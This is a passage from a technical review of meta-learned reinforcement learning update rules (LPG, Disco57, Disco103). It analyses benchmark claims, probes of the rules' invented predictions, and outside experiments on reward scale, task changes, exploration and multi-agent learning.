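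| Sokoban | yes | yes | below Disco103 | close to MuZero |

The ProcGen result for Disco57 is probably the best evidence of transfer to a new benchmark. A rule meta-trained only on Atari beat human-designed methods, including on games whose levels keep changing. However, ProcGen has a lot in common with Atari, since both consist of short, two-dimensional arcade games with a small set of buttons.

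On NetHack, which is less like Atari, DiscoRL's agent placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 NeurIPS competition. The agent got no extra rewards designed for NetHack and no hand-made subtasks, so the result is better evidence about the rule's quality. But the ranking shows only how many entrants did better, and they had submitted their systems four years before the DiscoRL article appeared.

The project page lists DMLab-30 among the benchmarks that were new to Disco57 but gives no score for it. A score could have been especially useful, since DMLab-30's three-dimensional tasks look and play quite differently from Atari games.

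Disco103 did better than Disco57 on all three benchmarks that were new to both. *Paper Notes* takes this as support for the claim that a broader set of environments produces a better rule, but Disco103 also had 61% more agents and nearly twice as many core-hours, and any of these differences could have contributed. Disco103's advantage on ProcGen is even weaker evidence about transfer, because only Disco103 had trained on those games.

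Oh and colleagues also report that the rule still works when agents have many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to discover it. If this holds widely, researchers could save compute by discovering a rule with small agents and then using it to train large ones.

### How far "state of the art" goes

The title of the *Nature* article calls DiscoRL's algorithms state-of-the-art. The results above support the more cautious claim on the project page, that DiscoRL either outperforms the state of the art or performs competitively. Disco57 came first in the published comparisons on Atari and ProcGen. On NetHack, agents trained with it came third, and on Sokoban even Disco103 was slightly behind the best system.

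Luo credits Disco103 with state-of-the-art performance on Atari and ProcGen, but it was meta-trained on both. Disco57's result on ProcGen is the only first place in *Paper Notes* that a rule achieved on a benchmark it had not been trained on.

The comparison also depends on the baselines. The only one *Paper Notes* names is MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan before each move. Disco57 scored higher than MuZero on Atari and took less time to run. MuZero is a strong baseline, but it is a complete system and not just an update rule, so differences in the networks or in planning can affect the scores as much as differences in how the agents learn.

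The amount of experience matters as well. According to Gaspard, each agent in the published Atari evaluation trained for 200 million environment steps, using a large convolutional network with four image frames as input. A rule that is best under these conditions may not be best with less experience or a smaller network. In Gaspard's own tests, with 4 million steps per agent, Disco103 had a lower average return than DQN on four of six tasks.

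The 200 million steps also leave out the 34.2 billion used to discover the rule. Leaving them out would be unfair to hand-designed methods if the rule were needed for only one game. It is more reasonable if many people reuse the rule, because it only has to be discovered once. The count also leaves out work on hand-designed rules, which researchers have spent years adjusting on Atari.

Outsiders can check only some of these results. The public code includes the weights for Disco103 but not for Disco57, the rule behind the score of 13.86, so anyone who wants to reproduce that score would first have to repeat the discovery run. The Disco103 weights do work outside Google DeepMind. In the PyTorch version by asystemoffields, an agent learned to catch every ball in Catch within 400 updates, but Catch is far simpler than any of the published benchmarks.

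All of these benchmarks are games with a finite set of actions, and the rule's design depends on that. It outputs a target probability for every action, and the agent makes a separate prediction z for each one. A robot arm can apply any torque within a range. LPG's formula can at least be computed for such an agent, because it needs only the log-probability of the action taken. To use DiscoRL, someone would have to divide each joint's torque range into a few settings. With six joints and three settings for each, there would be 729 combinations, and z alone would have 437,400 numbers. A more compact design might avoid this, but the published results do not show whether the rule would still work.

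Atari research has also continued since the article, with papers such as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), so the record of 13.86 is best read as a 2025 result. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) brings automated discovery to continuous control by a different route, using a language model to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms. On 17 control tasks, the evolved versions improved on the project's own implementation of SAC, a standard hand-designed algorithm for continuous actions, by a median of 39.8%. The average return rose from 5,094 to 9,054 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but only from 3,733 to 3,786 on the four-legged Ant, a gain much smaller than the variation between runs. These improvements are relative to SAC, so they do not show how the evolved algorithms would compare with Disco57 or Disco103.

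## What the invented predictions encode

Two rules could earn the same benchmark scores with quite different predictions, so the scores alone don't show what the predictions y and z encode. Researchers can compare a prediction with a known quantity, such as the value of the state, which gives correlational evidence. They can also change the prediction and measure the effect on the rule's targets or the agents' return, which gives interventional evidence.

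A prediction may contain information that the rule never uses. Suppose one of the numbers in y is 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1 in the three cells of the corridor. These are a tenth of the values for an agent that always steps right, so multiplying them by 10 recovers the value function. But if the rule gives this number a weight of 0, agents would learn just as well without it.

### Values at several horizons

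Oh and colleagues ran four tests of LPG's prediction. In the first, they fixed a near-optimal policy in one tabular grid world and let the rule update only the prediction, y. Fixing the policy gave each state a constant true value to compare with the prediction. To guard against overfitting, they used a task and action set that the rule had not been trained on.

Oh and colleagues plotted the 30 numbers in y as maps of the grid. Some were high around the good objects, and the high values spread to nearby states much as the true values did. They take this as a sign that the rule trains agents to predict future rewards and bootstraps from those predictions.

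The maps are better evidence that the rule learned to predict rewards than that it learned to bootstrap. The rule's LSTM carries information about rewards backwards through 20 steps, while an agent in the training grid worlds can cross the board in at most 12 moves. If the test grid was similar, the rule could have raised y around a good object without using any later prediction. The maps also come from a single grid world, and the comparison with the true values is only visual.

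The second test measured the similarity. Oh and colleagues generated y for many grid worlds with a discount factor of 0.995. They then trained a probe, a small network that takes a state's y and estimates the state's true value at discount factors from 0.995 down to 0.9. For comparison, they trained a second probe whose only input was a value estimate from TD(λ), the standard bootstrapping method, also at a discount factor of 0.995. They scored both probes by their squared error on ten grid worlds not used to train them.

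At a discount factor of 0.995, the probe that used y was almost as accurate as the one that used the TD(λ) value. At lower discount factors, the probe that used y was more accurate, even though the rule had received 0.995 as its discount factor when it updated y.

A single value estimate mixes near and distant rewards, so a probe cannot reliably recover values at other discount factors from it. At a discount of 0.995, one reward of 1 that is ten steps away has a value of 0.951, and two such rewards about 148 steps away have almost the same value, 0.952. At a discount of 0.9, the first case has a value of 0.349 and the second a value of nearly 0. A prediction of 30 numbers has room to store near and distant rewards separately.

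The test therefore shows that y contains more information than a single value function, but because it compares 30 numbers with one, it doesn't show that y is better than a hand-designed prediction of the same size. One useful control would be to give the agent such a prediction, such as 30 value estimates with different discount factors or the distribution of returns that C51 uses. Another would be to train y with an untrained rule, since even random weights can pass on some information about nearby rewards. Oh and colleagues included neither control.

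The result at 0.995 is also better evidence of bootstrapping than the maps. If an agent received the same reward at every step forever, the first 20 steps would account for 88% of its return at a discount of 0.9, but only 9.5% at 0.995. The rewards in one segment could therefore provide most of the information needed to predict returns over the shorter horizon, but the longer horizon would require information from beyond the segment, which only y can supply. This evidence is not conclusive, because states with many rewards nearby may also tend to have many later, so a probe could predict long-term value from short-term information.

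Neither test shows which of this information affects the agent's policy. The probe has access to all 30 numbers, but the rule's network φ compresses y to one number before passing it to the LSTM, so the probe may recover values that φ discards. The rule must use y somehow, because in the long tabular chains information about the final reward has no other way to reach the first action. But it could rely on the value at discount factor 0.995, the value at a shorter horizon, or some mixture.

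An intervention could help settle whether the rule uses the values that a probe can recover from y. An experimenter could change y so that the probe's estimate changed at only one discount factor, and then measure the change in π̂. If π̂ stayed the same for every such change at 0.9, for example, the rule would not be using the short-horizon value. Oh and colleagues did not run this kind of test. They also applied the probe only to grid worlds, so y could relate differently to value on Atari, where many agents learned less well.

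### Two starting points for the same prediction

The third test is whether y converges to a definite meaning. In tabular settings, ordinary bootstrapping provably converges to the expected return of a fixed policy. LPG has no such proof. Oh and colleagues note that its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge.

"Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" measured the divergence KL(y₀ ‖ y₁) between two copies of the prediction y that started from different random values and were updated by the same rule. The copies became almost identical as the updates continued. The published curve is an average over 128 grid worlds.

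The test suggests that the environment and the policy largely determine y in these grid worlds. If the final prediction had depended on the random start, two otherwise identical agents could have ended up with very different values of y for the same state, and a single frozen rule would have had trouble interpreting both.

Agreement between the copies is still a weak test. A rule that always set ŷ to 1/30 for every category would pass perfectly, although its predictions would contain no information about the environment. The probe's results rule out that explanation for LPG. Two copies could also agree while both moved through the same cycle, so a small divergence does not prove that either has stopped changing. The curve is also an average, which could mask a few grid worlds where the copies stayed further apart.

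Even perfect agreement in all 128 grid worlds would not prove convergence in others. The result makes a failure to converge less likely in grid worlds drawn from the same distribution, but it gives little information about an Atari agent, where changing y in one state also changes it in others through shared weights. In ordinary learning the policy changes as well, so the prediction has to track a target that keeps changing.

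### Replacing the invented prediction with a value function

The fourth test changes the rule's design by replacing y with a TD(λ) value function. This variant, LPG-V, trained more stably than full LPG but ended with a worse rule.

This comparison measures return directly, which the first three tests do not. It suggests that on the 15 training tasks, a rule can gain more from an invented prediction than from a standard value function.

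But the comparison with LPG-V doesn't show what makes y useful. LPG-V replaces the 30 numbers in y with one, fixes what that number means, and fixes how the agent learns it. Any of these changes could explain the lower return. The extra horizons that the probe found are one plausible explanation. To test it, researchers could give LPG-V several value functions with different discount factors. If LPG-V then matched LPG, the extra horizons would probably account for most of the difference. If it still did worse, y would probably contain other useful information or benefit from its meta-learned update.

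Oh and colleagues conclude from these tests that LPG's predictions can almost recover value functions at various horizons. This fairly describes the information in y on grid worlds, but claiming that LPG has rediscovered the value function would also require evidence that the rule uses y as a value.

### What DiscoRL's predictions respond to

DiscoRL agents already have a conventional value estimate, q, so there is less reason for y and z to duplicate it. On the project page, Oh and colleagues state that the discovered predictions identify important features of upcoming events on moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and future policy entropies. In a second-hand account of the analysis, *Paper Notes* adds that the predictions depend on different parts of the image than the policy and value function do, and that future predictions strongly affect current targets.

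According to *Paper Notes*, the predictions often spike before important events such as large rewards. This evidence is correlational, and a value function also rises as a reward approaches, though the time-scale of the rise may distinguish the two. In the version of the public code that Luo describes, the discount factor is 0.997, so the value of a single reward of 1 is already 0.970 ten steps before it arrives and rises by only about 3% after that. At a discount of 0.9, it would rise from 0.349 to 1 over the same ten steps, much more like a spike. The spiking predictions could therefore be a new kind of event detector, or they could be ordinary value functions with a shorter horizon, like those the probe recovered from LPG.

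The game of Catch shows why such signals are hard to interpret. Suppose some number in y rises as the ball falls. It could encode the expected reward, the time until the episode ends, or just the height of the ball. All three are correlated when the agent usually catches the ball. An experimenter could distinguish expected reward from the other two by placing the paddle too far away to reach the ball in time. The expected reward would then fall, while the other two would change as before.

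The second finding concerns policy entropy. With two actions, a policy that chooses between them with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and one that chooses the first action 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.199. Advance information about entropy could help the rule, for example because outcomes are harder to predict when the agent's later actions are nearly random. But the rule already receives the policy at later steps of the same segment, and the hand-designed output p predicts the policy one step ahead. An invented prediction would therefore add most when it concerns behaviour beyond the end of the segment. The published descriptions do not establish that the rule uses the invented predictions in this way.

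Future entropy can also correlate with value. A trained agent's policy may have low entropy in states that lead reliably to a reward and high entropy in states where every action is equally bad. To show that y contains separate information about entropy, an analysis would have to compare states with similar values but different future entropies.

The finding about image regions is evidence that y and z are not copies of q, since copies should respond to the same parts of the screen. The different regions suggest that y and z depend on different features of the game than q does, perhaps an object that matters later but has little effect on the current action. The finding does not show whether those features influence the agent's learning.

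The last finding comes closest to answering the question because it is based on an intervention. *Paper Notes* reports that perturbing future predictions considerably changes the current targets. In a test like this, an experimenter could take a recorded stretch of 28 steps, change the prediction y at step 15, and rerun the rule with the same rewards and policies. Any change in the target for step 10 must then come from the changed prediction. Such a change would show that the rule bootstraps, meaning that it builds targets partly from the agent's own later predictions.

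LPG's tests do not include an intervention as direct as this perturbation, but the perturbation shows only that predictions affect targets. It does not measure how much return the agents would lose without the predictions, or identify which part of the information in y causes the effect. *Paper Notes* concludes that there is still no "clean semantic theory" of what each learned signal represents.

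### Useful without being informative

A prediction can also help an agent for reasons that have little to do with its content. In an agent with shared layers, the loss for y changes weights that the policy also uses. This training might keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early, or help the shared layers learn useful features, even if having y as an input did not improve the update rule.

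Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, report a possible case of this. They used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, in tasks such as flocking and cooperative navigation. They found that one auxiliary prediction was close to maximum entropy, with its probability spread almost evenly over 600 categories, yet they describe it as vital for preventing the policy from collapsing.

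The reported entropy of 8.485 nats cannot be right as stated, because the maximum for a distribution over 600 categories is ln 600, or about 6.40 nats. If the unit is bits, the maximum is 9.23 and the prediction reached 92% of it, which would fit the paper's description. The figure could also be a sum over more than one prediction.

A high-entropy prediction can still carry information. With two categories, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) both have nearly maximum entropy, but if the prediction is one in some states and the other in others, a network could amplify the difference. A better measure would be how much the prediction varies from state to state. LPG's meta-training also included a term that favoured high entropy in y, so a spread-out prediction can partly result from this design choice.

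Stopping the training of y and z is one way to measure their total contribution. Luo's experiments include agents for which the loss weights of y, z and p are all set to zero, but this cannot isolate the invented predictions because it also removes the hand-designed p. The rule also still takes the untrained outputs as inputs, so any drop in return could come from missing information, from unfamiliar inputs, or from the shared layers no longer being trained by these losses. To separate these explanations, an experiment could keep training y but replace it with a constant in the rule's input. The loss on y would still train the shared layers, but the rule would get no information from y.

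### Disco103 has no known formula

According to Luo, the original analysis of what DiscoRL's predictions mean and how they bootstrap used the Disco57 rule. The public weights are for a different rule, Disco103, so outsiders can experiment only on that one.

The findings may well carry over to other rules in general terms, but not category by category. Swapping two categories of y throughout a rule's inputs and outputs gives a second rule that trains agents equally well. Category 7 in one rule may therefore correspond to category 412 in another, or to a mixture of several. Researchers would need to repeat the probes and perturbations on each rule. Comparing independent discovery runs would show whether meta-training tends to invent the same predictions. Gaspard used DiscoRL's procedure to train a new rule with a 600-number prediction, but compared only the agents' returns.

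Even agents trained with the same rule can perform similarly but have different representations. Luo tried three ways of dividing returns into the 601 categories of Disco103's value head. Agents scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on Catch with all three, but the effective number of categories used by their average prediction ranged from 1.47 to 2.22. This difference is easy to explain because the value head has a known meaning, but y and z have no known meaning to serve as a reference.

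In 2020, Oh and colleagues suggested that studying discovered rules could help researchers understand what a good update rule looks like and design better ones by hand. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares methods on factors including interpretability, the number of samples they need, and training time.

Luo contrasts Disco103 with Discovered Policy Optimisation (2022), in which researchers analysed a simpler learned update and replaced its learned component with a closed-form expression. Disco103 is much harder to treat this way, because each target can depend on 27 numbers at each of up to 28 steps, as well as on the state of the lifetime network. That is too many inputs for anyone to plot the function and recognise its shape, as one might with a function of two variables.

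The 2026 work on Disco103 has not produced a formula. Luo intervened on the rule's persistent state and showed that it can affect learning, but did not show what any particular part of it represents. Luo and Li study how agents trained with the rule behave with other learners. They also measure the entropy of a prediction, which describes its spread but not its meaning.

Researchers can use A2C's formula to predict some things about its updates in any new environment before an agent has trained there, such as which actions an update will make more likely. Anyone can download Disco103's weights and compute its targets for a particular stretch of experience, but they can infer little from those targets about what the rule would do with different experience.

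Disco103 may not have a single objective. Ordinary bootstrapping produces updates that are not the gradient of any function, and Disco103 can build its targets for the policy, y and z from one another in equally one-sided ways. Meta-training selected its weights for return on 103 environments. Researchers cannot tell from those weights whether the updates will favour the highest-reward behaviour in another environment, so they have to train agents there and measure the return.

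## How Disco103 behaves in conditions unlike its training

Outside researchers can learn little from Disco103's weights, so they have had to study the rule by training agents with it. Three preprints from late 2026 report such tests. Luo used small games and changed one condition at a time, such as the size of the rewards. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six standard tasks. Luo and Li trained agents alongside partners that were also learning.

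An agent can fail these tests because it learns slowly, in which case more experience would help, or because learning is unstable, so that some agents succeed while others with the same settings collapse. The rule may also rank policies wrongly and keep moving the agent towards behaviour that earns less reward than behaviour it has already tried. Wrong ranking is the most serious problem for a designer, because further training makes the agent worse. The tests include many cases of slow learning and some of instability, but no clear case in which the unmodified rule ranked policies wrongly for an agent acting alone.

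### Small agents, short lifetimes and ported code

During meta-training, DiscoRL's agents learned from images for at least 20 million steps. The agents in the three preprints had much smaller networks, and most learned for 100,000 to 4 million steps. The results therefore mainly concern early learning, which puts a rule that learns slowly at first at a large disadvantage.

The code around the rule also affects the results. Luo used a PyTorch port and checked it against Google DeepMind's code: after one update from the same inputs, the agents' weights agreed to within 0.0003. But some earlier runs used a coefficient from one step too late in Retrace, the method that builds the value targets. In those runs, Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 on CatchBig, a 24 × 24 version of Catch. With the original code's indexing, the gap was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only this one of eight comparisons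 clearly changed, but it shows that a small difference in a port can be mistaken for a weakness of the rule.

Users of Disco103 must also choose the learning rate. The public Catch example uses 0.01, while the released configuration uses 0.0003. Luo tried both on CatchBig, with 12 agents at each rate and 1.16 million steps per agent. At the lower rate, agents finished with a score of 0.995 and took about 500,000 steps to come within 10% of that score. At the higher rate, they finished at 0.974 and took 133,000 steps to come within 10%. A2C finished at 0.970, PPO at 0.908 and DQN at 0.884, so Disco103 at least matched the hand-designed methods at either rate. Gaspard used 0.01 for Disco103 on every task, and a lower rate might have given better final scores there too.

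### Rewards a thousand times smaller or larger

Neither LPG's design nor Disco103's guarantees that the rule works when rewards are much larger or smaller than in meta-training. Luo tested this by multiplying every reward in Catch by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. He then divided the agents' returns by the same constant and rescaled them so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. The table gives average scores for 12 agents per setting after 116,000 steps.

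| Reward multiplier | Disco103 unchanged | Persistent state held at zero | Moving averages held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Luo counts a reward multiplier as usable if the score is at least 0.8. By that standard, the unchanged rule works across a millionfold range of rewards. Disco103's second LSTM carries a memory, called the persistent state, from one update to the next. When Luo reset it to zero after every update, the usable range shrank to multipliers from 1 to 1,000. Holding the rule's moving averages of advantages and value errors at their early values also made agents fail with the smallest rewards.

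The lower end of the six-decade range is uncertain. When Luo reran the unchanged rule at a multiplier of 0.001 for another experiment, on a different graphics card, the 12 agents averaged only 0.679. Using that score would reduce the range to five decades.

Even so, Disco103 was far less sensitive to reward scale than A2C. A2C scored 0.993 with normal rewards, but 0.002 when rewards were multiplied by 1,000 and 0.008 when they were multiplied by 0.001. Adding PopArt, which normalises value estimates, raised A2C's score with the large rewards to 0.996 but did not help with the small ones.

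Small rewards are hard partly because of how the value head represents returns. A return of 0.001 becomes about 0.0005 after compression, so the target puts only 0.05% of its probability on the point 1 and the rest on 0. But compression cannot be the whole explanation, because Luo found that agents still depended on the persistent state with two other versions of the value head, one of which did not compress returns.

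The range was also six decades wide on CatchDense, but only three on CatchLong, which has longer episodes. On CatchLong, agents scored 0.144 at a multiplier of 0.001. In MinAtar's simplified Breakout, Disco103 kept at least 80% of its normal performance at every multiplier from 0.01 to 100. In MinAtar's Freeway, it kept only 15% at 0.1 and 17% at 0.01. These two estimates are very uncertain, with intervals from below 1% to about 70% or 80%, which suggests that some of the eight agents learned and others did not. A2C kept less than 1% at the same two multipliers.

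These failures look like slow or unstable learning. Agents with the unchanged rule scored near or above random play, whereas a wrong ranking could have pushed them below it. Agents scored reliably below random only on CatchDense when Luo held the persistent state at zero. The difference was slight, with a score of −0.131 at a multiplier of 0.001.

### Holding and transplanting the persistent state

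Setting the state to zero shows that the rule needs a nonzero state when rewards are small, but not whether the state has to keep changing. To test this, Luo let agents learn normally for 400 rounds of updates, then froze the state while the agents' weights continued to change. At a multiplier of 0.001, these agents scored 0.673, almost the same as the 0.679 scored by agents whose state could keep changing. In this task, the state seems to work like a setting that is established early and then stays fixed.

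Luo next tested whether the content of the state matters by copying it from a donor agent to a new one. Each donor trained for 400 rounds with rewards multiplied by either 0.001 or 1,000. The new agent started with the donor's state but fresh weights, an empty replay buffer and new moving averages. In one version the state could change after it was copied, and in the other Luo restored the donor's state after every update. The table gives the scores of new agents whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001.

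| Source of the state | State free to change | State held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| donor with the same small rewards | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| donor with large rewards | 0.531 | 0.017 |
| random numbers | 0.684 | 0.445 |

A fixed state from a suitable donor worked at least as well as normal learning, while one from an agent with large rewards prevented nearly all learning. Agents partly recovered if that state could change. This reduced the loss from a mismatched donor by 0.393, though with 12 agents per cell the interval runs from 0.079 to 0.861. At a multiplier of 1,000, every combination scored above 0.99, so the choice of state made little difference.

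The state therefore carries information related to reward scale, which the rule uses to train agents on small rewards. The final states on Catch support this, since about 99% of the variation between them was between reward scales and 1% was between agents with the same scale. Luo tested several directions within the state but could not establish which ones have the effect, because none of the eight comparisons gave a result distinguishable from zero.

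Zero is also an unusual value to hold the state at. At the smallest reward scale, holding the state at fixed random numbers gave a score of 0.445, while holding it at zero gave 0.004 in the earlier experiment. Some of the damage from holding the state at zero may therefore come from that particular value rather than from the loss of memory in general.

In harder games, the state also helps with ordinary rewards. Holding it at zero lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.338 on CatchLong and from 0.974 to 0.790 on CatchBig. Freezing it after 400 rounds on CatchBig gave a score of 0.951, so most of the benefit again came from what the rule had stored early in the agent's lifetime.

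### Tasks without clear endings

Disco103's inputs normally include a signal that an episode has ended. Luo hid this signal in Catch while the game continued to reset. Disco103's score barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.997, while PPO's fell from 0.985 to 0.738 and A2C's from 0.996 to nearly 0. A2C recovered when Luo supplied an artificial signal every 29 steps. In MinAtar Breakout, hiding the signal reduced Disco103's reward rate by about 5%, a slightly larger drop than PPO's or DQN's but a smaller one than A2C's.

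The ball and paddle still return to their starting places when the signal is hidden, so the task is not continuous. Luo therefore used two other games that never reset. In CatchStream, the ball bounces and the agent receives a reward or penalty whenever the ball reaches the bottom. Disco103's 12 agents scored 0.939, compared with 0.769 for DQN and 0.006 for A2C. In Tracking, the agent moves a cursor along eight positions and earns a reward whenever the cursor is on the same position as a wandering target. Disco103 scored 0.731 in this game, compared with 0.964 for DQN.

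The Tracking result probably reflects slow learning. All 18 DQN agents reached Luo's performance threshold, typically after 57,000 steps. Half of the Disco103 agents reached it, typically after 285,000 steps, which is close to the end of the 348,000-step run. More of them might have reached it in a longer run.

### When the task changes partway through

Luo also changed the rules of Catch after 87,000 steps and let agents learn for another 87,000. One test swapped the effects of the left and right actions. Over the period after the swap, Disco103's average score was 0.563 and DQN's was 0.049. These averages alone don't establish that the discovered rule adapts much better.

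But Disco103's replay buffer held 28,672 transitions, while DQN's held 100,000. At the swap, DQN's buffer still contained all the agent's experience under the old controls. This outdated experience made up more than half of the buffer for the next 50,000 steps, so DQN kept learning that left meant left. Disco103's buffer contained no old experience after 28,672 steps.

| System | Average score after the swap | Score at the end | Average steps to reach 0.8 |
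|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.563 | 0.965 | 46,300 |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 | 0.049 | 0.351 | only 1 of 18 agents reached it |
| DQN, buffer of 28,672 | 0.656 | 0.940 | 31,200 |
| DQN, buffer emptied at the swap | 0.881 | 0.934 | 9,600 |

With equal buffers, DQN adapted faster than Disco103, and faster still when Luo emptied DQN's buffer at the swap. Disco103's agents caught up and finished slightly ahead, so their deficit clearly reflects slow learning.

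Disco103 finished ahead of DQN when Luo moved the reward instead. It averaged 0.523 and ended with a perfect score, while DQN with the equal buffer averaged 0.453 and ended at 0.736. Emptying the buffer raised DQN's average to 0.622, but its final score was only 0.788.

Disco103 also did well when Luo swapped the actions in MinAtar Breakout. Its agents' return was 9.8 before the change and 8.8 at the end of training, while A2C finished at 5.2 and PPO at 5.3. In Catch with reversed observations, Disco103 finished at 0.992 and A2C at 0.326.

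These agents' ability to adapt does not seem to come from the persistent state. In the action-swap test, agents whose state Luo had frozen well before the change averaged 0.553, almost the same as the 0.563 of ordinary agents. The losses for y, z and p made a large difference on a bigger, 16 × 16 grid where the task did not change. Agents trained with these losses averaged 0.96 over the second half of training, and agents trained without them averaged 0.05, though this comparison also removes the loss for the hand-designed p.

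In one test of the link between reward and behaviour, Luo reversed the sign of the reward in Catch partway through training, much like changing the reward at the corridor's exit from 1 to −1. Nothing in Disco103's structure requires the rule to respond correctly, but the agents did change their behaviour, and both Disco103 and A2C finished with scores close to 1. Disco103 took longer, averaging 0.71 after the change compared with 0.90 for A2C. The result is encouraging, but the test is easy, because missing a ball takes much less skill than catching it.

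### Rewards that are hard to find

DeepSea is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and finds the main reward only if every move is correct. Each additional row halves the chance that a random agent will succeed. Luo gave agents 12,000 episodes at three depths and counted how many ever found the reward.

| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
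| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

At every depth, Disco103's agents found the reward less often than agents that acted at random, probably because their policies became less random before they had found anything. The same was true of DQN's agents, so the problem is not specific to learned rules. A2C's agents did about as well as random ones. Adding an entropy bonus, which is meant to keep a policy random, did not help. In another experiment, most agents trained with Disco103 solved DeepSea up to depth 12 without the bonus, but only up to depth 10 with it.

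Finding the reward once was also not enough for an agent to keep reaching it. At depth 14, 12 of the 15 A2C agents found it, but the success rate at the end of training was 0 for both A2C and Disco103.

When an agent fails because it has not found the reward, the failure most resembles slow learning, although more time may not help if the agent's policy has already settled on moves that do not lead to the reward. The failure does not mean that the rule ranks policies wrongly, because the agent has no experience that would show which policy is best.

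### Familiar games with unfamiliar agents

Gaspard tested Disco103 on four Atari games from its training set, but with agents very different from those used in training. Each agent had two layers of 64 units and read the console's 128 bytes of memory. He also tested it on two control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander. The table gives the average return of five agents after 4 million steps, with the standard deviation across agents.

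| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97.2 ± 3.4 | −82.5 ± 2.9 |
| LunarLander | 93.7 ± 24.7 | 188.2 ± 73.9 |
| Breakout | 1.55 ± 0.52 | 9.18 ± 1.09 |
| Space Invaders | 219.8 ± 56.9 | 297.1 ± 45.7 |
| Q*bert | 873.6 ± 466.5 | 409.0 ± 115.6 |
| Seaquest | 440.5 ± 93.9 | 388.5 ± 185.1 |

DQN led on the first four tasks and Disco103 on the last two. With five agents per method, the difference on Seaquest is too small to mean much. The lead on Q\*bert is larger, but the agents varied widely, and the best one scored 1,656.5.

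The comparison probably favours DQN in two ways. When Gaspard evaluated the agents, DQN's agents always chose the action with the highest estimated value, while Disco103's agents still sampled actions from their policies. The agents also trained for only a fiftieth as many steps as in DiscoRL's published Atari evaluation. On Q\*bert, Disco103's average score rose from 327 at 500,000 steps to 874 at 4 million, so slow learning explains at least part of its weakness early in training.

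The most surprising result is on Breakout, where agents trained with Disco103 averaged 1.55 and agents trained with a rule whose weights were still random averaged 1.42, a difference well within the noise. DQN's score of 9.18 shows that a network of this size can learn something useful from the memory bytes. GREMLIN's rule, which had never trained on Atari, also beat Disco103, scoring 3.48.

Training the rule on Breakout therefore did not ensure that it would work on Breakout with every kind of agent. The agents in meta-training had convolutional networks, whose outputs may respond to an update quite differently from those of a small dense network. The game's basic rules are not the problem, since Disco103 earned slightly more reward per step than A2C in MinAtar's simplified version, which shows the agent a small grid of objects.

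It is not possible to tell from the final scores alone whether the Breakout agents were learning slowly or had become unstable. A failure on Pong, another game from Disco103's training set, is easier to classify. Luo trained 30 agents on the full Atari version, and none improved on its starting score by as much as two points. After a million steps, he tested one network on 18 observations and found that every unit in its first layer output 0. Such a network computes the same output for every screen. The units also pass no gradient back to their weights on those screens, so learning is unlikely to restart. This is instability, but the agents' settings could be the cause as much as the rule. Luo treats the failure as a reason to check the agents before drawing any conclusion about Disco103.

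### Learning beside a partner

Disco103's meta-training environments each had one learning agent. When an agent's partner is also learning, the same action can have different consequences as training goes on, so old experience becomes less reliable. Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, in this setting.

They began with three standard tasks in which simulated particles chase or avoid one another or spread out to cover fixed landmarks. Disco103's return, averaged over training, was lower than MAPPO's in all 24 pairs of runs. Compared with IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO separately, Disco103 did better on the cooperative covering task and worse on the other two.

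Team return does not show which agent has improved. Suppose two people carry a table and one becomes much stronger. The pair will do better even if the other has learned nothing. Luo and Li separated the two contributions with a partner-swap test. They saved both agents before and after training and measured the return of all four combinations. J₀₀ is the return of the two untrained agents and J₁₁ that of the two trained ones. J₁₀ pairs the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained partner, and J₀₁ pairs the untrained agent with the trained partner. The team's gain is then

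J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀)

The three terms are the agent's own contribution, the partner's contribution, and an extra amount that appears only when both are trained.

In a navigation task where each agent has to reach its own goal, the team's return had risen by 1.066 after 131,080 steps. The agent's own contribution was −0.119, meaning that the trained agent did slightly worse than its untrained version when each was paired with the untrained partner. The other two terms together account for 1.185.

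This does not prove that training made the agent worse in every sense, because it may have learned to rely on things that only the trained partner does. Comparing J₁₁ with J₀₁, which keeps the trained partner and changes only the agent, would test that. However, Luo and Li also paired the agent with ten unfamiliar partners, and its return with them changed by −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agent had therefore not gained a skill that was useful with other partners.

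Slow learning is the best explanation. When Luo and Li kept the partner fixed in its untrained state, Disco103's team gained nothing over the same period, while MAPPO's gained 0.672. With a learning partner and eight times as many steps, Disco103's average return with unfamiliar partners rose by 1.383 from its starting value, compared with 1.249 for MAPPO. Its return with its own partner also overtook MAPPO's, at 1.829 compared with 1.742, though that difference fell just short of significance in one of the paper's two statistical tests.

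Disco103's teams earned slightly more reward than MAPPO's but completed the task less often, in 67.7% of episodes compared with 94.5%. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103's agents settled on a compromise in which they stayed close to the goals without both arriving. If so, the rule correctly favored the behavior that earned more reward. The reward was an imperfect measure of what the task was supposed to achieve.

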